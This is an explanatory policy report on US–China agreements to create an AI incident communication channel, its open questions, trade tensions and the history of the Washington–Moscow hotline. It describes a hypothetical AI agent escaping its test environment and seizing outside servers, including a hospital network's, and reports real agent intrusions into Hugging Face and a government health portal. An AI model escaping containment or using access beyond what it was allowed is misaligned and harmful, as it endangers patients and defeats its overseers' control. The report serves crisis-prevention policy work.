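# AI emergency contact points between governments, and how they could become permanent crisis channels

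## What is an AI emergency contact point?

An AI emergency contact point is an office or official that a government designates to exchange warnings with a counterpart in another government when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across a border. The contact point can be reached at agreed hours. Governments have long kept similar links for nuclear accidents and military crises, and more recently for cyber incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did not say publicly who would answer it.

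Suppose a company in one country is running an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent escapes its test environment and starts taking over outside servers for their computing power, including some that hold the records and schedules of a hospital network in a rival country. Hospitals postpone operations and divert ambulances to the next city. Within two hours, the rival's cyber agency traces the traffic to the company's country, and officials have at most the rest of the day to tell their leaders whether this is an attack. The server logs may not be enough to decide, because an agent looking for servers and an intelligence service rehearsing for a war can leave similar traces. The company's engineers may already know what went wrong, and their government may know an hour later. But without an agreed contact, that government doesn't know whom to call,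 and whoever answers can't tell whether the caller has the authority to speak for it.

*US, China plan AI incident channel* (VOA, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose example of an incident governments might discuss over such a link is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The article also describes two recent intrusions. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident set the United States and China against each other. If a similar one did, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times,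 2026).

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer a working definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026). The definition covers discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance drifts over months. The hospital case fits the definition on almost any reading, but lesser events are much harder to classify.

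### How it differs from other channels

Strictly speaking, a hotline is a dedicated communication link, though newspapers tend to use the word for any emergency link between governments. The best-known hotlines connect national leaders. They suit decisions that only a leader can make, but in the hospital case someone first has to explain what a piece of software is doing and how to shut it out. Elmgren and Koh complain that the two existing links between the United States and China, the leaders' hotline and the militaries' Defense Telephone Link, don't provide the specialist knowledge needed to judge what an AI failure means. The military link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A contact point works at a lower level and passes the matter up when necessary. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident in nuclear command-and-control systems should reach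 both leaders quickly.

Regular dialogues are scheduled in advance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical experts in the key agencies of both countries, at which they would share information and research without bargaining over it. Such meetings make it easier to set up an emergency contact. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Axios for *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that dialogues are where you "learn who you need to call in an emergency". But a name remembered from a past meeting is less reliable than an agreed number that someone answers at any hour.

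A company's report to its own regulator does not cross a border. Such reporting goes one way, typically from industry to an authority, after the event and within a set period, according to slides by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, for a May 2026 workshop (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, signatories report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even the two-day deadline would fall after the officials in the hospital case had decided what to do. A contact point still depends on such reports, because a government cannot pass on information it has not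 received. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

An AI emergency contact point can be as small as one official with a phone and a deputy who covers weekends. This makes it easy to set up, but it can easily be lost when the official changes jobs. A contact point might grow into a permanent crisis channel, which is a standing institution with its own staff, written procedures and the political authority to act on the information it receives.

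### The four jobs

Emergency links between governments can do four jobs, and a bare contact point is not equally good at all of them.

The simplest use of a contact point is to notify another government that a defined kind of incident has happened or may be about to happen. In the hospital case, the company's government could do this before the hospitals understood the fault. A government can also report an incident that began elsewhere. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China calling Washington after learning that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country has begun gathering resources on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure.

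The hospital's government then needs to ask the other government whether the system is theirs, whether anyone ordered its actions, and whether it is still running. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security, describes the main use of hotlines as clarifying who or what was responsible for an escalation. Ruhl gives the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the United States would want China's military to know that the drone's actions are unintended. Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to technical facts about an incident. It would not handle attribution, the work of establishing who is responsible, and attacks already attributed to a state would go through other mechanisms. Their reasoning is sound, because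 accusations would soon crowd out most other messages. But in the first hours, the hospital's government does not know whether another state attacked it, and it would want to use the channel to find out.

Coordinating a response requires a phone line and, at both ends, people within reach who understand the systems. The company has to cut off the agent's access and hand over a list of the machines it touched, and defenders at the hospitals have to act on that list while the agent is still active. Ruhl thinks the two governments might have only minutes in the worst cases.

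The last job is to review the incident afterwards, as airlines and hospitals do with their near misses. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would assign this review to a standing dialogue, which would also agree on definitions, share routine information and write the procedures for notification. That seems right, because an official on duty can send a warning and answer questions about it, but a review needs time, records and some willingness on each side to admit fault.

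### Confidence-building measures

Contact points are a type of what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what either may possess or build. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, before the phrase was in use. The *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War signed at the close of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, established the phrase in diplomacy. The signatories wanted to reduce the danger that one state would misunderstand another's military activities because it lacked "clear and timely information".

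Under their main remedy, a state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops would tell all the other signatories at least 21 days ahead, or as early as it could if it arranged the manoeuvre at shorter notice. The message would give the manoeuvre's general purpose, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. States could also choose to announce smaller manoeuvres and large troop movements, and to invite foreign observers. The signatories recorded that even the rule on large manoeuvres was voluntary. American officials, in a paper now at the Ford Library, called advance notice and the exchange of observers "modest but significant", and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them.

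None of the Helsinki measures limited the size of an army. A government could send 200,000 troops on exercise near a border and still comply by announcing it three weeks before. Arms control limits what states may own or deploy, so each side needs a way to check that the other has complied. The Helsinki signatories addressed disarmament in a separate part of the text, where they expressed interest in it but set no limits. A treaty can include both arms control and confidence-building measures. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe limited tanks and aircraft, and states also exchanged military data under it, which Shoker and colleagues cite as a confidence-building measure.

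The Helsinki model only partly fits AI emergencies. Military manoeuvres are planned months ahead and their troops can be counted, whereas a runaway agent is unplanned and AI has no agreed threshold as clear as Helsinki's 25,000 soldiers. A closer AI equivalent of the Helsinki rule would be Ruhl's suggestion that each country give notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. For emergencies, Ruhl uses a different precedent, the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accidents involving nuclear weapons.

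### Inadvertent escalation

These measures address the danger of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack, or a limited act for a larger one. In the hospital case, ministers might conclude that their country is under attack and order their own hackers into the other country's power grid. The other country, knowing that it had attacked nobody, would see an unprovoked strike and retaliate, and both governments would believe they were acting in defense.

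Shoker and colleagues, following the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, use three narrower categories. An accident occurs when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders or operators make a situation worse by using an AI system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict occurs when uncertainty about how algorithms behave prevents states from signalling clearly. The hospital case starts as an accident and could end as unintentional conflict.

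Their historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged it to be civilian, but he trusted the Aegis over his own judgement and did not tell the Vincennes.

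A more recent episode involved China directly. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which relays CNN's findings, an analyst had entered details of the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it, and had then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the intelligence. CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying.

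If the account is right, a contact point would have been of limited help. A second reading inside the American military stopped the boarding, and before that reading the officials in charge did not know they had an AI failure to warn anyone about. A contact point would have been more useful if the boarding had gone ahead, as a way to tell Beijing quickly that it was a mistake.

### Why contacts come first

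The main argument for starting with contacts is that they demand little of governments. Elmgren and Koh count a voluntary notification channel "among the lowest-cost instruments" open to either government. Shoker and colleagues give reasons that apply to confidence-building measures generally: few parties have to agree, states stake less national credibility than they would on a treaty, and they can change or drop the arrangement as the technology develops. Contacts also don't require verification. A cap on the training of AI models would need some way to check what runs in the other side's data centres, whereas a warning needs only a sender and a receiver, although the receiver may not believe it.

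Contact points also don't require either side to limit its technology, which may matter most between the United States and China. At the two governments' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, participants told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". Washington has little appetite for limits either. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center saw almost no support among policymakers there even for formal talks with China on AI governance. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with risks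 that both sides already recognise, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

One objection to emergency contact points is that a promise that is easy to make is also easy to break, and a government has the most to gain from breaking it during a crisis, when the other side needs it to hold. Elmgren and Koh also acknowledge an American concern that China would demand concessions merely for joining, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They answer that neither side can demand concessions for a channel that both believe they need, but that holds only as long as both are about equally worried. A deeper objection, which researchers have attributed to China's military, is that such measures normalise brazen behaviour, because a country that can explain itself by telephone will take more risks. This objection has some force for naval patrols close to another country's coast, but less for a software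 accident, which embarrasses the company and its government whether or not the contact point is used.

### How the idea reached AI

The first proposals mainly concerned armed forces. In January 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed a similar idea, modelled on the 1972 agreement for managing encounters between the American and Soviet navies.

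In August 2023, Shoker and colleagues moved the discussion to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that underlie chatbots and AI agents. Their paper reports the proceedings of a meeting that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants' list of measures begins with crisis hotlines, followed by incident sharing, published documentation of models, marks that show where content came from, joint testing and crisis exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The participants were cautious about hotlines. They thought that success might require the two sides to already hold similar views of the risks, and they left open which model behaviours would count as an incident and why anyone would agree to report one. They also set cyber risks aside because they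 thought the subject deserved its own forum. Three years later that looks like a large omission, since specialists now mention AI agents breaking into other people's computers before any other kind of incident.

Governments took up the idea in the same year. At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about what the Los Angeles Times calls a red phone for AI. The Geneva talks then went badly, but interest in emergency planning grew inside China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) records that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other experts called for institutions for AI "emergency preparedness" in September 2024, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services a year later. Outside government, *Trust by Design* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, listed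 incident notification protocols among the measures Washington and Beijing urgently needed. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, have since proposed confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, which would include the hospital case.

According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. That changed in the spring of 2026, after the American AI company Anthropic built a model called Mythos, whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. By May, American officials were telling reporters that they wanted a channel for communicating about AI, though its form was still undecided.

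## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They announced both at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, in separate written statements that each contain one sentence about the channel. Officials have since described broader understandings, including one on human involvement in military decisions, but only in speeches and interviews.

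### The record before September 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at the Woodside summit on 15 November 2023 that their governments would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. Only one meeting followed, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

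Six months later, the leaders made a more specific statement. On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only that decision and gives neither side a way to check on the other. It also doesn't address accidents that occur before the decision is made. If an AI system misread a radar return and led a president to believe that missiles were on the way, an order to fire back would still comply with the principle as long as a person gave it.

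The Trump administration did not take up the subject until May 2026, when Trump went to Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls the trip the first visit by an American president since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have since applied to relations as a whole. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had discussed AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists thought the promise of the summit's new consultation channels was uncertain.

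An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, reports that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI, which the 2024 round had treated as a matter of diplomacy and science. It attributes the change to the trade teams' many previous meetings and fairly stable way of reaching each other. It also predicts that the dialogue would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. By July the two sides were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They would be the first on AI under the Trump administration.

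### The September agreement

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before the summit. On Sunday 20 September he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any other activity that crosses borders. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and ABC News noted that Xinhua gave no specifics on AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, had already called the mechanism an "initial outcome" of the talks, though publicly it was still only a US proposal.

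Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on Friday the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's list of eight points appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table shows the Chinese wording next to the American wording, which is taken from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

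| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
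| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two passages match almost clause for clause. Officials most likely negotiated a common text, and each government then put in its own name for the technology.

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry responded politely but did not adopt the term, and the Chinese government's own list uses "AI" throughout. In the translation given in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry "attaches importance" to the American position, "respects the US side's wording" and suggests that all parties discuss the matter further. The Reuters report in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* says that Beijing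 values the American term, which readers could easily mistake for acceptance.

The difference is harmless for most purposes, because American officials now write "SI" wherever they used to write "AI". It could matter more for the channel, because the only stated condition for using it is that an "SI incident" (in the White House's description) or an "AI incident" (in China's) has occurred. Outside the administration, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. By that definition, the runaway agent in the hospital would qualify under China's description of the channel but not under the White House's. No official has argued for this reading, and one line in the operating procedures could rule it out.

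"By November" could mean before the month begins, but China's wording, "in November," makes clear that the exchange is due during the month. It is less clear what the two sides meant by an exchange. The Korea Times took it to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, while the Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, describes a separate session between officials. UDN counts the September talks as the first round of the dialogue, with Bessent and He as its two chairs. That would explain why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange when they were only just announcing the dialogue.

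Less conspicuously, the new wording replaced Bessent's notification mechanism with a communication channel and dropped his condition about national security. It is broader and requires less. A communication channel exists as soon as both sides can reach each other, while a notification mechanism also requires them to decide what they will notify each other about and when. China may have insisted on the looser phrase, or the drafters may have run out of time before the summit.

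Alongside the AI agreement, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the Chinese list says should happen "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed this work. The Chinese government lists it separately from AI, so if an AI system failed aboard a warship, an officer could reasonably think that either the military line or the AI line was the right one to use.

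### What officials have said since

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds from his remarks that either government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. This goes further than the September texts by setting a threshold, though only with the word "serious", and by giving the task of warning to the government whose model has gone wrong, which is most likely to know the cause. UDN's report, in Chinese, similarly describes a channel for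 major AI emergencies.

Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in control of the technology. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary lists neither subject. Bessent was reading from written remarks, but they describe American expectations and do not commit Beijing to anything.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account contains nothing else on AI, including on the incident channel or the dialogue. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could set out how the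 channel will work. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan, according to the analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The next day Trump made a larger claim, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on the technology. This was a change of tone. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, and at the APEC summit itself he had opposed what he called "globalist regulation". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump may simply have been giving a new name to the dialogue and the channel.

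Bessent's claim was more precise. In a CNBC interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different commitments. The first would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps its choice of route. The second would cover only the launch of major operations, so a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

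VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how it would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that he supported the principle but warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

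The leaders joined Vladimir Putin that day in issuing a declaration that reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They issued no similar text on military AI. This does not show that Bessent misreported the conversation, and Xi's public remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account. But if the two governments later disagree about what the presidents said, they will have no common wording to consult, whereas they do for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

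### What the public texts leave open

The day after the fact sheet appeared, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kinds of notification each side would give. Just over seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public materials still did not specify the channel's staff, the threshold for an alert or the steps that would follow one. A week earlier, Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the channel.

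Suppose that the company's government in the hospital case wanted to use the channel tonight. The published sentences leave it without answers to several practical questions:

- Which office should it call? Neither government has publicly named an agency. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, according to UDN, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier are not people one rings at night about a compromised server. The duty could go to a cyber agency, a foreign ministry or a leader's own staff, and each would bring different knowledge and different authority.
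- Does the event qualify? The September texts do not define an incident. Bessent's "serious" would probably include a hospital network, but it is hard to say whether it includes a stolen model that nobody has used yet, or an agent that broke into a system and did no damage.
- Will anyone be there? The texts give no hours. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, depending on the season, so a channel that worked only in office hours would almost never have both ends open at once.
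- What should the message contain, and in what form? The texts do not say whether officials would telephone, write or speak by video, in which language, or which facts a first warning should include.
- What must the receiver do? The hospital's government might owe an acknowledgement, or answers to follow-up questions, or nothing at all. The texts are also silent on whether it could share the warning with the hospitals themselves.
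- Is the company's government obliged to call in the first place? The two countries agreed to establish a channel. Neither text contains a promise to use it.

Some of this silence may be deliberate. Governments have no reason to publish a duty officer's telephone number, and they may have exchanged names privately. But a wholly secret arrangement would work badly for AI, because the first people to notice a failure will often be a company's engineers, who need to know roughly what their government wants them to report. Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether the channel works. Kyle Chan, whom EconoTimes also quotes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that.

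The next session of the dialogue is the obvious place to settle these questions, but its date is uncertain. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November, but it named no official as the source. It cited Bessent only on the preparations, which he confirmed on 10 November had begun, with the two teams working out the agenda and the participants both in person and online. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no date announced by either government except that of the leaders' meeting.

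### Chip controls and the trade truce

Because trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, trade disputes could disrupt the channel. The truce in the two countries' tariff war was due to expire on 10 November, but Bessent announced in September that they had extended it by two months, NDTV reported, so it now runs until about 10 January 2027. At the same summit, the leaders endorsed tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction and started the work of a new Board of Trade. These arrangements give both governments a reason to keep their negotiators talking, but also create more issues for them to dispute. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, China is on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, and its shipments of rare earths, minerals that industry depends on, remain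 far below their level before the trade war escalated last year.

Chip controls affect AI more directly. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect three days later, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American government is also considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own.

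For China, the incident channel and the chip rules are hard to separate, because the United States is asking it to be open about its AI failures while also trying to restrict its supply of computing power. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. China has not said it accepts those terms, and its delegation could turn the talks to export controls again, as it did in Geneva.

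Bessent proposed the channel, but he also negotiates the truce and defends the chip restrictions. In the same CNBC interview, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official with a malfunctioning model to report might well wonder whether the United States would use the report to argue for further restrictions. If Bessent's trade talks broke down, the channel would also lose its main American supporter.

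Still, the arrangement survived the new chip rule in November. Xi received Trump on the day the rule came into force and called for more coordination on AI safety. Bessent maintains that competition will not affect the understanding on military AI. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University thinks China has been patient because Xi's aim has been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China has much more reason to continue the dialogue than to finish the channel, because naming an office and accepting a trigger would create obligations that further talks would not. Neglect therefore looks like a greater danger to the channel over the next few months than a formal withdrawal by either side.

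Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in December, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that both leaders confirmed the meeting in September. The Chinese list from that month refers to Miami only by recording that the two leaders intend to attend each other's summits, and it sets no AI agenda for the meeting. Miami is the last meeting on their announced schedule before the truce runs out. If they leave without naming who will answer the channel, trade officials will still have to choose, with a tariff deadline a few weeks away.

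## How did the Washington–Moscow hotline become a set of permanent institutions?

The Washington–Moscow hotline, like the channel of September 2026, began with a short text that left much unspecified. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their leaders by teleprinter, a machine that sends typed messages over a wire. Over the next 25 years they added a duty to report nuclear accidents, rules for warships that met at sea, and an office in each capital that exchanges notices day and night. Most of the traffic has gone through those two offices, and very little of it has concerned a crisis.

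### The delays of 1962

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that in 1958 Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct link. Two years later Gorkin put the idea to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and to John F. Kennedy, who was then running for president, and both were interested. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June, but the talks stalled.

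That October the two governments came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his staff "could only pray" that the man would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl. According to Electrospaces (2012), a blog on secure communications, a second, tougher message from Moscow arrived while the White House was still drafting its answer to the first. Pressed for time, both leaders communicated through the news media.

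Messages took hours to arrive, so either leader could be answering an offer that the other had already withdrawn. The United States repeated its proposal in December 1962, and the two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

### How the link worked

The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is three short paragraphs. The link was "for use in time of emergency". Each government agreed to take responsibility for the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum does not define an emergency or require either side to use the link in one.

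The 1963 memorandum included an annex on how the hotline would run. Each government had to designate an agency responsible for the link, and the two agencies could agree on further operating instructions without going back to the diplomats. The annex also covered equipment, languages, encryption and what to do if the line failed.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone. The first proposals were for a voice line, but officials chose text because they feared that an outburst, a clumsy phrase or a bad translation during a call could make a crisis worse. Simon and Simon describe the teleprinter as a "cooler medium", which gave leaders time to think about what they had received and what they were about to send.

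Washington sent its messages in English and Moscow sent its messages in Russian, so the sender controlled the exact wording and the receiver's own translators interpreted it. Each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed the giver's alphabet, with a year's spare parts. The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding machines. Each government prepared the coded tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and the embassies delivered them. This meant neither side had to reveal the ciphers it used for its own secrets, which probably made the arrangement easier to accept.

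The main circuit was a telegraph line from Washington to Moscow through London and Copenhagen, according to the Aerospace Corporation's edition of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). If someone cut it, operators could switch to a radio circuit. They tested both circuits every day with routine messages to find faults before anyone needed the link.

The American teleprinters went to Moscow on 13 July on the diplomat Averell Harriman's plane, and the Soviet ones followed in August, according to Electrospaces. The link opened on 30 August, about ten weeks after the signing. To match that pace, the US–China incident channel would have to be working by early December 2026.

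For almost four years, neither leader sent a substantive message on the Washington–Moscow hotline. The two sides kept it free of other business so that routine use would not make it less effective in an emergency, according to the official account in FAS's *Hotline*. Apart from tests, they exchanged only annual New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident, a private website about an episode in the 1967 war. When the first real message arrived, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

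### June 1967

The hotline's first real test was the Six-Day War, which Israel fought against Egypt, Syria and Jordan from 5 to 10 June 1967. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was sympathetic to Israel, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would join in. Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record. None was longer than 500 words. Simon and Simon, who examined the whole correspondence, found that the Soviet side opened every exchange but one.

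Their study also corrects the hotline's reputation by showing that it played no part in the attempts to prevent the war. Neither side used it for more than three weeks before the fighting began, as Egypt expelled UN troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. When President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, wrote to each other on 27 and 28 May, they used ordinary diplomatic channels.

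In the first message, on the morning of 5 June, Kosygin called for an end to the fighting and urged Johnson to put pressure on Israel, but he proposed no specific steps. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted the message before the war and sent it to gain time for the Arab armies. They point out that it mentions fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been involved for hours, but they concede that Moscow may not have known this. Either way, a government could use an emergency link to look cooperative.

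After four years of tests, the two sides still had not agreed on how to begin a message. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow. He said the American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used that greeting in Johnson's first reply. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that he had been startled and that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. The archived text of the reply, Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), is correctly addressed to "Chairman Kosygin".

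On 6 June the link had its clearest effect. Soviet newspapers and radio had accused American forces of joining the attack on Egypt. American diplomats had already complained through regular channels without success. Johnson then made the same complaint directly to Kosygin, adding that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so the Americans kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

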